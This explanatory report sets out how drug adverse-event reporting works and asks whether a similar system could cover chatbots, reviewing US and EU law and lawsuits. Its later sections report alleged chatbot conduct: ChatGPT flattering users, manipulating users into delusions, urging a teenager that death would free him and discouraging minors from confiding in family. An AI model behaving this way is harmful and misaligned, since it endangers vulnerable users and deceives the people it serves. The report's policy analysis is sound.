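In most countries, companies that make medicines must report harms to a regulator in a standard form and by fixed deadlines, so a company that reports honestly is only doing what its competitors also have to do.

Regulators need these reports because the trials done before a drug goes on sale are too small to reveal every danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take the drug in trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have it. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have it. Trials are also often too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, and they tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

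### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness in the late 1950s. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, companies sold it in more than 50 countries. Cases of a rare limb malformation had emerged in Germany by 1959, but doctors did not publicly connect them with the drug until 1961. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to The Lancet that year, reporting malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. A German doctor, Widukind Lenz, independently raised the same suspicion. By then the drug had harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, about 40% of whom died.

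A doctor who delivered one such baby could easily have taken the case for a tragic accident. The pattern was much easier to see in cases collected from many doctors, but at the time nobody was responsible for collecting them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve thalidomide at the time because its reviewer Frances Kelsey considered the safety data inadequate. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links the drug to 17 births of malformed infants in the United States.

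Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Until then, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying if the FDA did not object. Clarke explains in *50 Years* that the amendments required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective, keep records of adverse events and report them promptly.

Britain also began collecting reports in 1964, through its Yellow Card scheme. Its Medicines Act, which took effect in 1971, covered only new drugs. Thousands of older products stayed in use without further review, including Primodos, a hormonal pregnancy test that some researchers suspected of causing birth defects. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a committee began assessing the old drugs in 1975 and finished in 1990. The World Health Organization started an international programme with 10 countries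 in 1968, and it now has more than 170 member countries and territories, according to WHO's *Networks*.

### Who reports, and what a report contains

American patients, relatives and health professionals may report a suspected drug reaction to the FDA or the drug company, but generally only the company is required to report. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires the company to review reports of adverse events from any source, including customers, its own studies, medical journals and unpublished papers. It must also have written procedures for receiving and evaluating them.

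Patients could not report directly to Britain's Yellow Card scheme until 2005, 41 years after it began. By 2014 they sent about 7% of the roughly 25,000 reports it received a year, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* gives a more recent average of around 60,000 reports a year, including those on vaccines and medical devices.

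A report becomes a valid case when it has four elements:

- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter;
- a suspected product;
- an adverse event.

The patient must be identifiable so that the regulator knows a particular person fell ill. A doctor who mentions that "several patients" fainted on a drug hasn't yet supplied a case. But the company doesn't have to name the patient, and in the United States it gives each patient a code and leaves out the name and address.

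These four elements are the minimum. A full US report also covers the patient's age, sex, weight and earlier illnesses, the dose and dates of treatment, other medicines, test results and a short account of what happened. It includes the product's lot number, which can help investigators trace a bad batch. The company must also give the date it received the information, so the FDA can check whether the company met the deadline.

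An adverse event report doesn't require proof that the drug caused the harm. The US definition of an adverse event covers anything harmful associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdose, abuse, withdrawal and a drug's failure to work. A company that files a report isn't admitting that its product caused the harm. This protection is sensible because the company's lawyers would otherwise have a strong reason to argue about every case before reporting it.

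### Serious events and deadlines

Two questions determine how quickly a US company must report an adverse event. The first is whether the event was serious, which depends on the outcome rather than how bad it felt. A severe headache that passes by evening usually would not qualify. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can qualify if they may require treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Developing drug dependency is one example in the rule.

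The company then checks whether the event was unexpected, meaning the drug's current label doesn't list it. A more severe or more specific form of a listed problem also counts as unexpected. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

| Event | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | As soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information |
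| Any other, in the first three years after approval | Every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end |
| Any other, after three years | Every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of approval |

The company must promptly investigate each 15-day case and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If it can't find out more, it should keep a record of its attempts. For events that occur in a study conducted after approval, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

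In each periodic report, the company has to analyse the period's adverse event reports, including those it already sent within 15 days. It also has to list what it has done about adverse events since the previous periodic report, such as changing the label or starting a study. Many other countries require similar documents, called periodic safety update reports.

Distinguishing expected from unexpected events saves work, but it can delay reports of known reactions. Once a label lists a serious reaction, the FDA may not receive a new case of it for up to four months while the drug is new, or for up to 14 months once it is older. The FDA could therefore take a while to notice that a known side effect has suddenly become more common.

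Companies must keep their records of adverse events for 10 years. If a company fails to keep these records or to report adverse events, the FDA can withdraw its approval of the drug.

### Finding a signal

The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates. Someone could read a few hundred reports a year and look for patterns, but at this volume the FDA also needs statistics to decide where its staff should look first.

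One common method compares how often an event appears among the reports for one drug with how often it appears among the reports for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the event for the drug in question, and *b* is the number of reports of other events for that drug. For all other drugs in the database, *c* is the number of reports of the event and *d* is the number of reports of anything else. An invented example shows how it works:

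| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The event appears in 30 of the 1,000 reports for drug X (3%) and 100 of the 20,000 reports for other drugs (0.5%), so the PRR is 3%/0.5% = 6. If the proportion were the same for drug X as for the other drugs, drug X would have five such reports instead of 30.

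A high ratio based on one or two reports could easily be due to chance. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and in this example it is about 93. Another common rule requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, to be above 1. Here the interval runs from about 4 to 9, so drug X passes both tests.

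A lower threshold misses fewer reactions but raises more false alarms. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), methods like these have detected many reactions earlier than other current methods, but not every type of reaction. Drugs are often the cause of some rare, serious events, so a regulator may want to examine individual cases of these without waiting for a high ratio.

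A high PRR is only a reason to investigate. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports to judge their quality and see whether they resemble one another. Outside researchers often can't do this properly, because the FDA's public data omit the written case descriptions to protect patients' privacy. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies nevertheless present high ratios as evidence that a drug is dangerous.

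### Why the ratio does not measure risk

The formula uses only counts of reports, not the number of people who took the drugs, so it cannot establish that drug X makes the event six times as likely.

Suppose a million people took drug X and two million took the other drugs. The database would contain 30 reports of the event per million users of drug X, but 50 per million users of the other drugs. People taking drug X would have reported the event less often, even though the PRR is 6. This can happen because drug X had fewer reports of any kind, about one per 1,000 users compared with 10 per 1,000 for the others, so the event makes up a larger share of its reports.

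The ratio can also hide a real problem. If news coverage of a different side effect brought in 4,000 more reports about drug X, the event would make up only 30 of 5,000 reports. The PRR would fall to 1.2, below the usual threshold, even though the same number of people had reported the event.

The ratio still gives some information about risk. The European Medicines Agency notes that, for known reactions, higher ratios tend to go with higher risks in studies that follow patients, though Cutroneo and colleagues call this correlation weak.

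### Did the drug cause the event?

Causality assessment starts with the individual case. The assessor first looks at the timing, because a rash that began before the first tablet can't be a reaction to it. The assessor then asks what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took less of it. Improvement supports the suspicion that the drug was the cause, and the evidence is stronger if the problem returned when the patient took the drug again. Doctors seldom restart a drug just to find out, since a second reaction could be worse than the first.

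The assessor also considers other explanations, such as an infection, another medicine or the illness that the drug was meant to treat. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use six categories, which come down to roughly the following:

| Category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no other cause explains the event, it improved after the patient stopped the drug, and it returned on restarting if the doctor needed that test |
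| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and another explanation is plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more information and may be able to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

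Suppose a patient develops a rash three days after starting an antibiotic, and it clears when they stop. A reviewer might rate the antibiotic as a "probable" cause if the patient had no other illness that could cause a rash, but would rate it as only "possible" if they also had a virus that often causes one. Two experts could reasonably disagree about the virus, and Cutroneo and colleagues note that no method of reviewing cases is a gold standard.

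This approach works best for harms that come and go. Stopping thalidomide after the birth could not restore a child's limbs, and nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have recovered without the drug. In such cases, investigators must rely more on comparing groups of people. McBride's comparison of 20% with 1.5% was persuasive because the difference was so large.

### What a regulator can do

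A regulator doesn't need certainty before it acts, and most of its options leave the drug on sale. It can:

- publish a warning or write to doctors;
- add the reaction to the label, or make an existing warning more prominent;
- advise against the drug for certain patients, lower the dose or recommend regular tests;
- require the company to carry out a study;
- limit who may prescribe or supply the drug;
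- suspend or withdraw approval, or press the company to stop selling it.

Withdrawal is rare because a dangerous drug may still be the best treatment for a more dangerous illness. The FDA also publishes a list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, of possible problems it has found in the reports. A drug can appear on the list before the agency has decided whether the drug is responsible, so doctors get an early warning, but some warnings are false alarms.

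### A fast response and a slow one

The antibiotic temafloxacin went on sale in the United States in early 1992. Within about four months, the FDA received around 50 reports of serious reactions, including three deaths. In some patients the red blood cells had broken down. The manufacturer, Abbott, withdrew the drug that June.

This was close to an ideal case for a reporting system. The reactions were unusual and came soon after treatment began, and doctors knew the drug was new, so each had good reason to suspect it. A few reports were enough to show a pattern.

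Acting on the risks of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, took much longer. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In November 2000 Merck's researchers published a trial in which patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The company argued that naproxen might protect the heart, which would explain the difference even if Vioxx did no harm. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo.

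Case reports were of limited use here. Heart attacks are common among older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have little reason to blame the tablets. But poor reporting doesn't explain the whole delay, because the company and the FDA had the first trial's results nearly four years before the withdrawal.

### Missing, stimulated and incomplete reports

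Most drug reactions never reach a reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked closely for reactions and then checked how many were in the official reports. The median share missing was 94%, and it was still 85% for particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

Doctors often don't report even extreme reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, for example, is an often fatal reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, of which the national reporting system had received only 4%, or about 27. Staff at one Australian centre did much better, reporting nearly 72% of severe skin reactions.

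Multiplying by 17 can't correct for the missing reports, because the share missing ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies in the 2006 review. Thirty reports could therefore represent 167 reactions or 1,500. The PRR is somewhat less affected by missing reports than a simple count, because it doesn't change if the same share of every event goes unreported for every drug. In practice that share varies, since a doctor is more likely to report a strange reaction to a new drug than a familiar one to an old drug.

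Adverse reactions are under-reported partly because some health professionals don't know about the system or don't think reporting is worthwhile. The MHRA estimated in 2014 that only 85% of British health professionals knew about the Yellow Card scheme. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

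Publicity has the opposite effect. After a news story, patients and doctors may report old cases or suspect a drug they would otherwise have ignored. If coverage tripled the reports of the event for drug X from 30 to 90 and changed nothing else, its PRR would rise from 6 to about 17, even though no more people had fallen ill. The European Medicines Agency warns that unfounded safety concerns can also increase reporting. But some of the extra reports may describe real harm that people had previously missed, so reviewers can't simply discard them.

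A large number of reports may also mean that many people use the drug. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary medicine, illustrates this with two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports for paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam. Because paracetamol is so widely used, these counts don't show that it is 73 times as dangerous. Sales figures can help researchers estimate how many people use a drug, but people may not take all the medicine they buy.

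The FDA warns that its drug database contains many duplicate and incomplete reports, and that nobody has medically confirmed the information in them. If a patient, a doctor and a company all report the same event, it may enter the database as three cases. *Why are there deadly drugs?* also refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

### Reports on medical devices

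The United States has a separate system for medical devices, such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Unlike a drug company, it must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Such reports make it possible to fix a dangerous pump before it injures a patient.

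According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, device manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report an event, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. If hospitals and nursing homes suspect a device caused a death, they must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints and check whether each one describes an event they must report. Complaints can be written, electronic or spoken, so customers don't need to know the right form.

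The public can search these reports in a database called MAUDE, which has most of the same weaknesses as the drug databases. It was also incomplete from 1999 to April 2019, because some manufacturers sent reports through an alternative programme that did not feed into it. The FDA later published that data separately.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace its separate databases with one and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. It planned to move device reports there by the end of May. In July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, as updated monthly, so the move may have taken longer than planned.

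## What must chatbot companies report by law?

Chatbot companies have far fewer reporting duties than drug companies. The clearest one in the United States comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) and starts in July 2027. The table compares it with other duties that can apply to a chatbot.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom and when | Does the public see it? |
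|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, every year from July 1, 2027 | Yes, on the office's website |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | National authorities, usually within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Not as a rule |
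| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Not as a rule |
| US medical device rules | The device's manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA, normally within 30 days | Yes, in a searchable database |

### California's yearly count

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some voice assistants and video-game characters. People use ChatGPT for much more than productivity, so it probably falls under the law, although OpenAI could dispute that. JCOTS notes that some analysts fear the exemptions will exclude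 mainstream chatbots.

Each year, an operator must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicide in harmful ways. The report may contain only this information and nothing that identifies a user, so a company cannot use it to disclose deaths it knows about.

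The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 show signs of suicidal intent, and each company makes one referral for every user its classifier flags. The first company's classifier catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, so it reports about 2,420 referrals. The second company's classifier catches only half and wrongly flags one in 10,000, so it reports about 850. The second company has missed far more people in danger, but a reader could easily conclude from its lower count that its product is safer or attracts fewer such people.

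The law requires companies to report the number of referrals rather than the number of people referred, so one user can account for many. Juliana Peralta told a Character.AI character 55 times that she felt suicidal, which could have produced 55 referrals. Companies also don't have to report how many users they have, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone. Reporting both the number of users and the number of people referred would make the figures much more useful without revealing anyone's identity.

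The count leaves out other harms entirely. For example, it probably would not have included Allan Brooks's conversations about number theory or Replika's unwanted sexual advances.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The right to sue could help the family of someone who should have received a crisis referral and did not. It is much less useful against a company that files its report late or leaves something out, because hardly anyone could show it injured them. The law sets no separate fine for a missing report.

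Even so, the reports will be an improvement because every operator must provide the same statistic. The law also requires operators to post details of their suicide procedures on their websites.

### Other states and Congress

New York passed its law on AI companions before California did, as part of its 2025 budget. The law requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but it doesn't require regular reports to the state.

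By the end of July 2026, 16 more chatbot bills had become law, out of around 100 introduced in 34 states that year. Several states, including Oregon, Washington and Colorado, modelled their proposals on SB 243. JCOTS lists yearly reports on "safety metrics and adverse incidents" among the provisions that most of the proposals share. These reports are less like the system for medicines than they sound, because an "adverse incident" need not be an injury. JCOTS recommends such reports for Virginia, and gives as examples the number of crisis referrals, the conditions in which the company made them, and inappropriate replies to people in a crisis.

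JCOTS also recommends that Virginia require companies to give users a clear way to report harmful conversations and to send the state a yearly report on the complaints they receive. Under its recommendations, the state would also collect data from local mental-health services on crises linked to digital products. This could reveal cases that users never reported to the companies, and the companies would not control the count. Virginia has not enacted any of these recommendations, and JCOTS admits that no state agency has the technical expertise to oversee them.

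Many of the new laws focus on children, partly because a White House executive order discourages burdensome state laws on AI but makes an exception for child safety. That exception makes child safety laws safer for states to pass, but it does little for adults who develop delusions.

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. JCOTS describes four bills:

- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.
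- The CHATBOT Act would forbid advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence.
- The SAFE BOTs Act would require break reminders and crisis procedures for minors, and a four-year government study of how chatbots affect their mental health.
- The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would require similar reminders and crisis resources as part of a wider law on children's online safety.

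As JCOTS summarises them, none of them would require companies to report injuries. The SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers. The study could produce better evidence than company reports, because researchers could follow the same children over time. But it would take four years, which is a long time in this industry, and a study of minors would not detect a sudden problem like the one caused by the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

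### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the rules for medicines. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death or serious harm to someone's health.

Most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with some AI in regulated products like medical devices. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules would therefore make little difference to most consumer chatbots.

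A different part of the Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This could cover a suicide linked to ChatGPT, but the developer would first have to find out about the death and decide that its model may have led to it. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would not have this duty. The model's developer would, but it may never hear from the app's users, much as OpenAI had no direct contact with Replika's users in 2020.

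### When a chatbot is a medical device

Whether a chatbot comes under US medical device rules depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Software is generally a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease.

A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression must tell the FDA if it learns that the chatbot may have contributed to a user's death. A company that says its chatbot helps people relax normally has no such duty, even if most of its users are depressed. This difference applies even when both chatbots use the same language model and a user of each dies after receiving the same dangerous reply.

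Basing a company's legal duties on how it markets its product makes some sense for exercise apps and meditation timers, which rarely hurt anyone. It works badly for chatbots, because people confide in them whatever the advertising says. It also rewards vague marketing, since a company that tests its product as a treatment and says so takes on more duties than one that hints at the same benefits and adds a disclaimer.

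States have tried to use other laws to address suggestions that chatbots can provide mental-health care. In August 2025 Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misled consumers by marketing chatbots as mental-health tools. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI concerns a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", which the state treats as practising medicine without a licence. Such cases may stop a misleading claim, but they don't require companies to report injuries on a continuing basis.

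### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Chatbot companies have no general reporting duty, so the main legal pressure on them comes from lawsuits. The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in the case Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The companies had asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a valid claim if they were true.

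According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The judge dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Character.AI argued that its app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, so the judge distinguished the app's design from what its characters wrote, and held that the app was a product for claims about design defects. Garcia had alleged several such defects, including that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. On this reasoning, a company might have to pay damages partly because it gave users no proper way to report a problem.

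In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the ruling, law professor Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is also a form of expression. This objection is fairly strong for another alleged defect, the characters' human mannerisms, because these appear in the text itself. It is weaker for a missing age check or report button, because neither depends on what the characters write.

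The companies also argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, gave users a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was unclear whether words strung together by a language model did so. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking.

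If chatbot output has full constitutional protection, states will find it much harder to restrict what chatbots write, and companies will have a strong defence against claims based on particular replies. The ruling did not settle whether it has that protection. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, who left room to change her mind once the parties had produced evidence.

### The settlement

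The parties never reached that point. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. Some accounts describe all five as wrongful-death cases, but Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* mentions two suicides among various injuries to young users.

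Google and Character.AI did not disclose the settlement terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. In February a law firm was still arguing in court that it was owed part of the settlement money.

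Garcia's case therefore showed that a family's lawsuit over the design of a chatbot app could survive a motion to dismiss, but it did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused her son's death.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. Sam Altman is also a defendant.

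Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits on October 14, each in its own state court. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then exposed those users to harm. Besides the harms described earlier, they allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their families, according to Open Magazine.

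*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states' complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages. They should therefore count as roughly one set of allegations, not eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. The states have reason to think this approach can work, since it resembles their litigation against Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion.

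Responding to a lawsuit by eight states alleging that ChatGPT harms teens, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is a fair point about lawsuits, which single out particular companies, and a reporting duty that covered every large chatbot company would address it.

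California sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. A public nuisance endangers or obstructs the public at large, so the claim does not depend on one person's injury, as Garcia's did. At least ten states have now sued OpenAI.

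Families and users have filed dozens of other cases. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of them, announced three more. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT turned their conversations to philosophy unprompted and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Their lawyers expect the cases to join the combined proceeding in San Francisco, which covers many of the claims about GPT-4o.

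As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for harming a user. The Italian fine against Replika's maker came from a regulator and concerned privacy law.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for reports

Lawsuits can reveal much more about one person than a yearly count. The allegations about Mathias Habib, for example, describe how his conversations developed over three months, but he would not appear in California's figures if nothing he wrote triggered a crisis referral. A court can also award compensation or order a company to change its product, which a report cannot do.

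But lawsuits are slow. Setzer died in February 2024, his mother sued eight months later, and the settlement came nearly two years after his death. Juliana Peralta's parents sued 22 months after she died. A drug company must report a serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. The families could hardly have sued that quickly, since they first had to discover the conversations, find a lawyer and decide whether they could bear a public case.

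Court cases are also a poor sample of the harms users experience. Lawyers have good reason to choose cases with severe injuries, clear transcripts and defendants that can pay. Someone who lost a friendship or spent two bad weeks believing in a false discovery may have no case worth bringing, but a thousand such reports could reveal a fault before anyone dies. A plaintiff has to argue that the chatbot caused the harm, which an adverse event report doesn't require.

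Liability can discourage a company from looking for harm. In Garcia's case, the judge let a claim proceed that Google had helped Character.AI distribute a defective product. That claim required Google to have known about the defect, and the judge relied on allegations that Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier model and warned about them. Goldman points out that Google could not yet present evidence of what it had done about those warnings. A cautious lawyer might conclude it is safer not to commission such research.

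A reporting duty reduces this problem by giving companies less choice about whether to report. Drug companies must pass on serious reports, and doing so isn't an admission of fault. SB 243 has no similar protection, but it hardly needs one because it doesn't require companies to report that anyone was hurt.

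## Would the medicines model work for chatbots?

Most steps in drug safety monitoring have a workable equivalent for chatbots, and a few would be easier because the company already has a record of what its product wrote. Deciding whether a chatbot caused one person's illness would be at least as hard as deciding whether a drug did. Several groups of researchers have proposed AI reporting systems that borrow from medicine, but only some were thinking of people who confide in chatbots.

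### What researchers have proposed

Frances and Ramos, writing in Psychiatric Times, went furthest by modelling their proposal on the whole process for approving and monitoring medicines, while most other proposals concentrate on what happens after release. They want stress tests before release, screening for the most vulnerable users, and public reporting of all adverse effects. But they also complain that the FDA's optional process for certifying chatbots is so slow that chatbots are obsolete by the time they are approved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make approval compulsory.

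In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a government-run system in which AI developers must report adverse events and users may do so. The system's designers would have to specify which events count, what a report contains, who reports, and who receives the information. The report advises starting with a narrowly defined set of harms and widening it later. Agencies would receive reports about the types of harm they already have authority over. The recommendations cover all kinds of harm from large AI models, so a state that adopted them would still have to decide whether a user's delusion counts as an adverse event.

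In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose much the same arrangement, with compulsory reports for the most severe events and voluntary ones for the rest. Three of the four authors also worked on the California report, so the two documents are not independent support for the idea.

A third proposal, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), describes a system in which people report specific bad experiences with one product, someone combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. In its ChatGPT example, users send OpenAI a transcript and a note. If the reports show widespread dangerous behaviour, the company goes back to the previous model and investigates why its own tests missed the problem.

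Dai and colleagues consider the second part essential, and illustrate why with two problems from spring 2025. Users complained on Twitter about ChatGPT's flattery, and likes and reposts quickly made it obvious that many people had the same problem. People whose relatives were developing spiritual delusions described them in Reddit threads, which remained a collection of individual stories. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is one reason OpenAI acted decisively on the flattery but not on the delusions, though they acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix.

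The proposal closest to the medicines model comes from *An Echo Chamber of One*, a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers. According to the paper, clinicians see the illness but not the model, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can enforce rules but lack the information they need to act. It proposes that clinicians report cases, researchers and developers find the cause, and regulators check that the company has fixed it. It suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme for the reports.

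The Yellow Card scheme has already moved some way towards covering chatbots. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* says it has a reporting service for software and AI. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what can go wrong. But manufacturers have a duty to report only for medical devices, and Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance for people using mental health apps* notes that some mental-health apps count as wellbeing products instead. The duty therefore leaves out the most important cases, since every case of severe harm identified in *AI and mental healthcare* came from a general companion app that nobody had intended for mental health. Covering those apps would require a change in the regulator's powers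 as well as a new reporting form.

### Which steps carry over?

The case report is the part of the medicines model that would work best for chatbots. Drug investigators often rely on a patient's memory of which tablets they took and when, whereas a chatbot company can look up every message and the time the user sent it. Identifying the product is difficult, because companies often change a chatbot without announcing it. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* argues that reporting methods need adapting to models that behave unpredictably, change continuously and depend on the dialogue. The company knows when it made each change, so it could keep a dated log of model versions and instructions and attach the relevant part to every report.

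The test for a serious event also partly works, because death, a hospital stay and lasting disability mean the same thing whatever the product. But a man who leaves his job and empties his savings because of a delusion may never enter a hospital, and sexual messages to a 12-year-old are serious without any medical outcome. A chatbot rule would need to name a few such events.

Beyond these, there is no agreed list of events. People use "AI psychosis" for delusions, for mania and for intense dependence, and *An Echo Chamber of One* calls for experts and former patients to agree on a working definition. *Digital Adverse Events* considers the similar label "AI-induced psychosis" too narrow and says it implies a cause that the evidence doesn't support. Even researchers who run trials report adverse events inconsistently. The MHRA cites a review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental-health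 products reported them in their main results paper. Until a definition exists, people filing reports could describe what they saw, such as a fixed false belief or four nights without sleep, and leave the diagnosis to someone else.

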